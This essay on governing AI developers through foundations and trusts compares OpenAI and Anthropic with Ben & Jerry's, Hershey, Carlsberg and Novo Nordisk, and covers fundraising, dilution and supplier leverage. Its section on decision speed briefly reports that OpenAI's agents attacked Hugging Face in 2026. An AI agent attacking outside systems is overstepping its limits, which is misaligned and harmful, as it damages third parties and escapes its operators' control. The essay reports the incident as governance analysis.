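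Drug companies are a closer comparison, because their products can kill people. But regulators must approve a drug before it is sold, so the Novo Nordisk Foundation does not have to decide whether it is safe enough. No American law requires a regulator's approval before a developer releases an AI model, so OpenAI's foundation has to do part of a regulator's job.

Two socially oriented, foundation-owned companies, Norway's DNV and Britain's Lloyd's Register, come closest to AI developers in subject matter. Both certify the safety of ships and industrial equipment, and customers pay for that work, so the mission brings in revenue. However, they inspect products that other companies build, while an AI developer builds its own.

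### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter use "guardians" for people who appoint their own successors and can override investors to protect a mission. Their argument has five steps:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors who want a return, and then let guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice.
2. A goal like benefiting humanity is open-ended, so a company cannot design rewards that make guardians pursue it well.
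3. Guardians with no such rewards and nobody to answer to may do too little, which is the usual worry. They may also do too much, and both hurt investors and set back the mission as they themselves understand it. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk".
4. This has happened at both companies whose investors had no way to dismiss the guardians, at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023.
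5. Older foundation-controlled companies offer no reassurance. The missions at Hershey and Novo Nordisk depend on profits, and Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have no investors to hurt.

They conclude that investors are safer with a "kill switch" for dismissing guardians, such as the shareholder override that Anthropic announced with its trust, and predict that few companies will install guardians without one. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, notes that Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, did not install guardians.

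The first two steps are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the two failures, and Ben & Jerry's is the clearer one.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it made an independent board responsible for the company's social mission and brand image. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finances and operations.

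For 20 years the two sides kept their disagreements private. The board says its objections stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008. In July 2021, the board overrode Unilever's objections and decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's license, because Israeli law did not let the manufacturer sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the West Bank.

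According to Gioino, several American states' pension funds responded by selling almost $1 billion of Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the manufacturer permanent rights to the business in Israel and the West Bank, which let him keep selling the ice cream there against the board's wishes.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9% stake. New bylaws barred Ben & Jerry's directors who had served more than nine years, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The ousted directors call this a purge, and Unilever calls it a lawful application of the rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). In August 2026 a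 federal judge ruled that the directors could not sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf but could challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

The damage to investors is less certain than the damage to the directors' own cause. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion of value in a short period around the announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the article they cite for the fall is about rising commodity prices squeezing its profit margins. They do not try to separate the two effects, as Klick and Sitkoff did for Hershey using rival companies' share prices. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

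### Was Ben & Jerry's the only earlier case?

The claim holds up well against the four older companies, and only Hershey comes close to a counterexample. Its other shareholders lost about $1.5 billion when the sale was called off in 2002, partly for the sake of the town. But the trustees had planned to sell, and the state and the town forced them to stop.

Triodos and Cafédirect are harder to dismiss as precedents, because both have outside investors and a mission that can cost them money. A foundation holds all the voting shares in Triodos, and investors hold receipts that carry the economic value. At Cafédirect, a nonprofit has a special share with a veto over changes that would weaken the company's fair-trade commitments. Fried and Reiter do not discuss either company.

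They could answer that "investors" means people who buy shares mainly for financial returns, whereas many people who put money into an ethical bank or a fair-trade company presumably want more than that. Investors in Triodos also help choose the foundation's board, so its guardians are not purely self-appointed. These replies defend the claim by narrowing it. Guardians may get on better with investors who knowingly chose the mission.

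OpenAI did try to recruit such investors, or at least to warn the others. After 2019 it told everyone who put money into its business to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Several investors still campaigned for Altman's return in 2023.

### What defenders of guardians can say

Two failures are too few to show how risky guardians are. Ben & Jerry's guardians served for about 21 years before their crisis and OpenAI's for nearly five, about 26 years in all. If the risk was the same every year at both companies, the best estimate is 2/26, or about 8% a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%. That range is equivalent to anything from about one crisis a century to one every four or five years. Fried and Reiter also say that guardians might work well indefinitely.

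Defenders can also argue that these guardians had too little power. Ben & Jerry's directors controlled the brand but not the business, so Unilever could give away the Israeli operation without their consent. OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft and leave the directors with a company that had almost no employees. Eldar and Ørberg conclude that guardians need independence from investors and a strong public supervisor. Fried and Reiter, who also examine the OpenAI crisis, want to make it easier for investors to dismiss guardians.

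The disagreement is partly about whether investors can judge a danger that threatens other people. Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave the guardians alone when humanity is really at risk. That is plausible if the danger is obvious, but guardians are most useful when it is not, and investors with billions of dollars at stake then have a strong motive to doubt it. Fried and Reiter also expected a stock market listing to dilute the holdings of Anthropic's founders, which would have made it easier for other investors to use a kill switch. Instead, the founders acquired a fixed majority of the general votes.

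Ben & Jerry's guardians may also have failed because nobody held them to their mission. The company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan" and listed 11 priorities on matters such as sustainability and ingredients. Fried and Reiter themselves think the boycott fell outside the mission. If so, a court or supervisor able to enforce the mission might have prevented the crisis without giving investors more control.

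Finally, the argument includes losses to investors and to the mission as the guardians see it, but leaves out benefits to everyone else. Suppose any safety delay costs investors $10 billion, and a delay that turns out to be needed prevents $1 trillion of harm to other people. Delays are then worth their cost on average if at least one in 100 is needed. Fried and Reiter answer that careful companies achieve little if careless rivals take over the projects they abandon. If rivals would cause 90% of the harm anyway, a needed delay prevents only $100 billion of harm, and at least one delay in ten must be needed to justify the cost. The case for guardians depends on how often they are right and on what competitors do, and an ice cream company provides little evidence about either. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could threaten humanity and say they do not know whether society is better off with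 OpenAI's guardians.

### Serving "all of humanity"

Hershey's trust serves the children of one school. Anyone can ask how many children the school admits and what the trust spends on them, and alumni can complain that the school has changed. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, which includes people who want AI to cure their illness next year and people who fear losing control of it. A director can therefore claim to be serving humanity whichever way a vote goes. Kurie calls the mission broad enough to justify almost any decision.

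A vague purpose also makes outside checks harder. An official can look at a lender's loans to certify that it serves poor communities. Eldar and Ørberg see no comparable test for public goods such as the responsible use of AI, so they fall back on government supervision.

A loosely worded purpose can still work, as it does at the Guardian, where people would notice if the paper closed or its owner ordered the editor to drop a story. An AI developer could add promises that are just as easy to check, such as publicly reporting each time its safety committee asks for a delay. Ben & Jerry's shows the limit of this approach, because its directors could ignore its mission even though it was quite specific.

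The lesson from Hershey that still applies to AI developers is that somebody outside the board needs the legal power to enforce the purpose. We can rely less on beneficiaries to raise the alarm when the beneficiary is humanity, so journalists, researchers and groups such as EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian organizations, have to do it on humanity's behalf.

### Decisions that take weeks

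The fastest interventions at the older companies took six weeks, when Pennsylvania stopped the Hershey sale, and 24 days, when the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced its company's board. At OpenAI, 24 days also passed between its agents' first suspicious activity, on June 27, 2026, and the company's public admission that they had attacked Hugging Face. Even at those speeds, a regulator or foundation would have acted after the damage was done. The Hershey sale was also easier to stop because a court could freeze it before any money changed hands.

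Rules that work in advance carry over best to AI developers despite this difference. A board can decide beforehand who sits on it, which warnings managers must pass on, and who may halt a test the same day. Denmark's requirement that auditors report a serious breach at once is a better model for AI incidents than annual reporting. Term limits and yearly evaluations are still worth having, but they can only improve later decisions.

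Term limits also need to be set by someone with no stake in whom they remove. Pennsylvania used a term limit to remove trustees who had stayed too long, while Magnum used one to remove directors who had fought its former parent. An AI developer could avoid the suspicion that a limit targets particular directors by writing it into its charter before anyone on the board had reached it.

Slower decisions also have a commercial cost. Fried told Gioino that having to win over a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Defenders would reply that a trust can't act as a check on a company without slowing some of its decisions.

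### Harm to people outside the company

Overspending by Hershey's trustees hurt their own charity, and Novo Nordisk's misjudgment of its market hurt its shareholders and staff. Those harmed had some connection with the organization and a reason to complain. By contrast, Hugging Face had no vote or board seat at OpenAI, and people outside AI companies may not know that a risky test is under way.

The people who do know often have a stake in going ahead. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders", because they are likely to care more about profit than the mission. Staff pressure was a useful check at Mozilla, but it is less dependable at a company whose employees could become rich if it grows quickly.

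Liability could bring AI developers closer to Hershey, where serving the mission mostly serves the investors too. If an AI developer had to pay for the harm its models did to others, carelessness would reduce its foundation's dividends, so even a board that cared only about income would have a reason to prevent accidents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may be a step toward such liability. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so liability gives its owners no extra reason to avoid a catastrophe that costs ten times as much as one that would bankrupt the company. Preventing harm on that scale would still depend heavily on the directors' judgment.

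## Can foundation control survive the capital that AI developers need?

Formal control can survive almost any amount of fundraising, because a company can give its foundation a special share that new shares do not dilute. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this, and investors have bought their shares anyway. But a controlling body without spare cash depends on investors, suppliers and staff to keep the company running, and they can seriously damage the company if they oppose its decisions. OpenAI's foundation also has almost all its wealth in the company it is supposed to restrain.

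### How a foundation-controlled company pays for growth

An ordinary company can sell new shares until its founders own almost nothing. A foundation that must keep control cannot allow that, and few foundations have the cash to buy a large part of every new issue. Their companies therefore rely on profit left after dividends, debt, and shares with few votes.

Retained profit limits how fast a company can grow without issuing shares. If it earns a return on equity of *r* and keeps a fraction *b* of its profit, its equity grows by *br* a year. Borrowing raises the limit. Suppose a company has assets of 100 that earn 10 a year, and pays 5% interest on its debt. With debt of 20, it makes a profit of 9 on equity of 80, a return of 11.3%. With debt of 60, it makes 7 on equity of 40, or 17.5%. If it keeps half its profit, its equity grows by 5.6% a year in the first case and 8.8% in the second.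 But if the assets earn only 2 in a bad year, the company makes 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second. After enough bad years, lenders can take a company away from its shareholders. That risk is more serious for a foundation whose purpose is to preserve one company than for a fund that owns shares in hundreds.

Foundations do seem to behave this way. Thomsen reports that the large Danish foundation-controlled companies studied between 1982 and 1992 had significantly more equity relative to their assets than other companies, consistent with their steadier earnings. Foundations tend to resist borrowing to pay for acquisitions. Between 2000 and 2012, sales grew by 4.8% a year at Danish foundation-controlled companies and by 6.7% at other companies. Over 12 years, those rates compound to 76% and 118%.

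A shortage of capital may not have caused the slower growth. The study of 1982–92 found no significant difference in sales growth, and the later one included many small companies whose owners may not have wanted to expand. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid mergers that would dilute their stakes, which is as much a choice as a constraint. He also thinks the limit on selling shares hurts large, well-established companies less.

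Companies can get around the limit by selling shares with few votes. Sweden's Wallenberg foundations go further by using a holding company, Investor AB. They have 23% of its capital but more than half its votes, and it controls many large companies through minority stakes. If Investor held 20% of one of them, the foundations' share of that company's profits would be only 4.6%. Thomsen wrote in 2018 that institutional investors had been refusing to buy new low-vote shares for decades, but AI developers have since had no trouble selling them.

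### Carlsberg and Catalent

The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's capital. If Carlsberg wanted to sell new shares, the foundation had to buy about half of them. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter, which now requires it to hold 51% of the votes but only 25% of the capital.

The looser charter soon helped the foundation keep control through a large takeover. In 2008 Carlsberg and Heineken bought the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle and divided it between them. Carlsberg doubled its share count to help pay for its part, raising about 30.5 billion kroner (then about $6.4 billion). Under the old rule, the foundation would have had to put in more than 15 billion kroner. Instead, its stake fell from 51% of the capital to about 30%, and it kept roughly three-quarters of the votes. The business Carlsberg most wanted was Baltika, Russia's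 largest brewer. Russia's government seized control of Baltika in 2023, and Carlsberg, still controlled by the foundation, sold it the next year.

The foundation holds 30.3% of the capital, so under the new rule the company can issue about 21% more shares before the foundation's stake falls to the 25% minimum. If the company needs to issue more after that, the foundation must buy shares or change its charter again.

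Novo Nordisk solved a similar problem in 2024 without selling any shares. It could not make enough Wegovy and needed more factories quickly. Its parent, Novo Holdings, bought Catalent, an American company that makes and packages drugs for other companies, for $16.5 billion. Novo Nordisk then bought three of Catalent's factories from its parent for $11 billion, mostly with borrowed money. Novo Holdings kept the other sites, which Novo Nordisk did not need.

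This worked because Novo Holdings, the parent, had decades of dividends and a large portfolio of other investments, so it could take on a business worth billions that its subsidiary did not want. The arrangement has a drawback for outside shareholders, because the controlling owner was one party to the sale and had elected the other party's board. But nobody outside the group gained any power over Novo Nordisk.

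### What AI developers raise

Neither method would raise nearly enough money to fund an AI developer. OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in March 2026, in which Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported another $11 billion in November, with up to $9 billion more to come, and a plan to list the company's shares in 2027.

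Anthropic raised money three times in 2026. It raised $30 billion in February at a $380 billion valuation (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value*, 2026) and $65 billion in the spring (Fortune, 2026). On November 20, it announced that its public offering had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold $26.0 billion of nonvoting Class N shares to seven technology companies on the same terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts the company's implied value at about $1.5 trillion.

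The last column of the table divides the new money by the valuation, assuming that each valuation includes the new money.

| Company and date | New money for the company | Valuation | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | 1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% |
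| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $118 billion | $1.5 trillion | 8% |

Anthropic has raised $213 billion in total, more than 30 times what Carlsberg raised in 2008. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have grown this fast on retained profit. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by 77% in a year to $50 billion, according to Deutscher. If its assets had to grow at the same rate, it would have needed a 77% return on equity and no dividends to avoid borrowing or selling shares.

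### Two rounds of dilution

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its foundation owns 26 of them, the same 26% stake that OpenAI's foundation held in October 2025. The company sells 10 new shares, then another 11, so each round adds 10% to the number of shares. If the foundation buys none, it ends up with 26 of 121 shares, or 21.5%.

The foundation has not lost any money if the price was fair. If the company was worth $500 billion, the foundation's shares were worth $130 billion. After a first round that raised $50 billion, the foundation would own 23.6% of a company worth $550 billion, which is still $130 billion. But it may lose control, depending on how the votes work.

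| Voting arrangement | Before the two rounds | After them | Later rounds of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26% of the votes | 21.5% | The foundation never had a majority |
| Ten votes on each foundation share, one on the others | 78% | 73% | The 12th round ends the majority |
| A special share that elects the board | Chooses every director | Chooses every director | No number of rounds changes this |

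With only ordinary votes, the foundation would have been the largest shareholder at best, and the other shareholders could have chosen the whole board without it. A special share would let it choose every director even if its stake fell to 1% of the equity, which is why OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can accept so many new shareholders.

The example covers about a year of fundraising by an AI developer. The two OpenAI rounds in the first table would have reduced the foundation's stake from 26% to about 22%, assuming all the promised money arrives and the foundation bought no shares. Someone who owned 26% of Anthropic at the start of 2026 and bought no more shares would have owned between 20% and 21% by the end of November. Shares given to staff would have reduced both stakes further.

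Dilution still weakens OpenAI's arrangement in one way, by making it easier for shareholders to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director. At the start, if the foundation opposed a removal, investors needed 90% of the other shares. After the two rounds in the example, they would need 85%. After five, they could remove a director without Microsoft's votes if all the remaining shareholders agreed.

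### Control without bargaining power

A special share determines who may vote, but people who can withhold money or work still have influence over a board they cannot elect.

Investors can influence a company without voting, by attaching conditions to their money. Of Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI, $35 billion depends on the company going public or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI's foundation could decide that a stock market listing would harm the mission, and it could appoint directors who agreed. But that decision would cost the company $35 billion, more than a quarter of the funding round, unless it reached the milestone instead.

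How much this matters depends on how soon the company needs money again. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its offering, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the year after September 30. Together, the cash and proceeds would cover more than three years of commitments at that rate, even without revenue. OpenAI has more than $665 billion of chip and data-center commitments, about 13 times its annualized revenue, and it intends to raise more money soon. For now, OpenAI's directors probably have more reason than Anthropic's to worry about what the next investor will think.

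Suppliers have influence through contracts that bind a company no matter who is on its board. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in commitments spread over many years, nearly all for computing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that these include more than $100 billion for Amazon's cloud services over ten years and $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX through 2029. SpaceX also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so Anthropic, like Mozilla with Google, depends on a rival. If Anthropic's directors stopped training new models for six months, the company would still owe SpaceX $7.5 billion for that period, though it could offset part of the cost by using some of the idle computers to serve customers.

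Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders and lenders. The seven companies that bought its Class N shares in November were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chip maker TSMC. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of the stock. Some of the suppliers' investment replaced funding they had already promised. Google's $10 billion purchase halved the $20 billion that Anthropic could still draw from it under an earlier agreement, and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counted towards a $5 billion pledge. This helped Anthropic because it no longer has to meet conditions to get that money.

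Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, so these two suppliers together have a larger economic stake in Anthropic than OpenAI's foundation has in OpenAI. Neither has a general vote. Their contracts set the milestones for further financing and the consequences if Anthropic does not pay its rent. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. A supplier with a large stake also has a reason to keep Anthropic healthy. The main danger to the mission is that the suppliers want Anthropic to buy and sell more computing, whatever its trustees think about safety.

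Employees can also put pressure on the board, because they own shares and can leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, staff had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many of them surely had other reasons for wanting Altman back. But although the directors had the legal right to dismiss him, they could not compensate staff for what they stood to lose. A listing may reduce this pressure, because employees who have already sold some shares have less at stake. But it also creates a daily share price that everyone else can use to criticize the board.

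### Do special shares solve the problem?

Defenders of the new structures can argue that if investors thought a mission-driven board seriously threatened their returns, they would have refused Anthropic's shares or demanded a much lower price. Instead they paid $93.5 billion for shares whose holders together have 49.9% of the general vote and no say over four of the seven board seats. Sales of the nonvoting Class N shares don't reduce the founders' voting power either. Under Anthropic's prospectus, these shares generally become voting Class A shares when an outsider buys them, but the Class A shares together still have 49.9% of the general vote, however many there are.

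A special share is a good answer to the financing problem that held back older foundations. Carlsberg's foundation had to change its charter to let the company grow, and the foundations in Thomsen's review gave up some growth to keep their votes. A developer with a special share can sell as much stock as people will buy.

A special share gives weaker protection against a different problem, which is that its holder can be persuaded to give it up. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation controls the company "so long as" it holds the Class N stock. Suppose OpenAI ran short of cash and the only large investor willing to help wanted the Class N rights cancelled. The foundation's directors could refuse, but the company might then fail, and the foundation could lose its wealth and its influence over AI. A board could honestly conclude that the mission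 required it to accept. Carlsberg's charter change happened for a similar reason, and the foundation needed official consent, though the change did not harm its control. OpenAI would have to give the state 21 days' notice.

The rights attached to the shares also don't guarantee full control. OpenAI's investors have their removal vote. At Anthropic, one of the trust's four board seats requires an additional approval, according to Zinner, and the founders and staff together can overrule the trust.

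Raising money from the public may also change what a company is willing to promise. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as trying to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He thinks it plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers write prospectuses to avoid lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of a company's ideals. But if the trust's directors later gave up a large part of the profits, investors who bought shares based on that description could reasonably complain, and the directors would have to defend a sacrifice the company had not told investors to expect.

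Cash would help the trust or the foundation more than extra voting rights. If a developer held enough to cover a year or two of commitments, its directors could stop a product without first asking investors. The developer could also negotiate a right to defer payments during a safety pause, though suppliers would presumably charge for that. Anthropic currently has such a reserve, whether or not anyone intended it for this purpose.

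### All the money in one company

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it had $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, a total of $167 billion, according to the tax filing quoted by Slashdot. At November's valuation, its 22% of the company would be worth about $275 billion, not counting the rights. Even Hershey's trust held about a third of its money outside the company in 2016. OpenAI's foundation has practically everything in one company, and it has no equivalent of the Guardian's endowment.

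This affects the decisions the foundation exists to make. At the end of 2025, a safety delay that cut the company's value by 4% would have cost the foundation $5.6 billion, more than 130 times what it gave away that year. The directors would not lose the money themselves, and a foundation that serves humanity ought to count the harm a delay prevents. But the directors would see the exact loss immediately and could only guess at the harm prevented.

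The concentration also suits the foundation's plans badly, because the foundation intends to spend money on protecting society from the risks of AI. If OpenAI caused a disaster, its shares would probably collapse just as that money was most needed. Eldar and Ørberg explain that European foundations can live off one company because they tend to own strong consumer brands or patented medicines, whose income holds up in bad times. OpenAI's income is new and unsteady. The company is spending so heavily that it is unlikely to pay dividends soon, so the foundation will need to sell shares or get cash from the company to make large grants. The foundation approved about $1 billion of grants in eight months of 2026 and had paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

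Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants the foundation to diversify in case the AI boom ends. Bret Taylor, the foundation's chair, sees its financial tie to OpenAI as an advantage, because the foundation will have more to give away if OpenAI succeeds. He has been right so far, since the foundation would have missed most of the gain on half its shares if it had sold them in October 2025.

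American law generally expects a foundation to diversify its investments, and the usual justification for not doing so is that the shares provide control. Hershey's trustees and the Novo Nordisk Foundation can make that argument, but OpenAI's foundation can't, because its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares and it would keep that power even if it sold all its ordinary stock. It therefore has a stronger reason to diversify than either of them.

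California took a different approach in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. According to the Chronicle, those deals put the charitable money into new foundations, such as the California Endowment, whose boards were separate from the companies. One, the California HealthCare Foundation, began in 1996 with about 80% of the shares of the insurer WellPoint but had to sell them gradually. The new foundations' job was to give money away, while OpenAI's foundation must also control the company that its money comes from.

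Selling shares would carry risks. If the foundation in the dilution example sold half its remaining stake to other investors, they would have just enough votes to reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director without Microsoft's help. A foundation with control and almost no stake would also lose little from its own mistakes, which is what investors in Ben & Jerry's parent company complained about. Keeping a moderate stake, say 10% of the company, might be a sensible compromise, because the foundation would still have a reason to care whether OpenAI survives and enough other money to pay for oversight if OpenAI objected.

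OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 will be the foundation's first easy chance to start selling shares. A tenth of the foundation's shares would be worth about $27 billion at November's valuation, less than a third of what Anthropic's public offering raised. But buyers may take a sale by the controlling foundation as a bad sign, and OpenAI will want the highest price. Nine of the 11 directors who would have to approve the sale also sit on the company's board.
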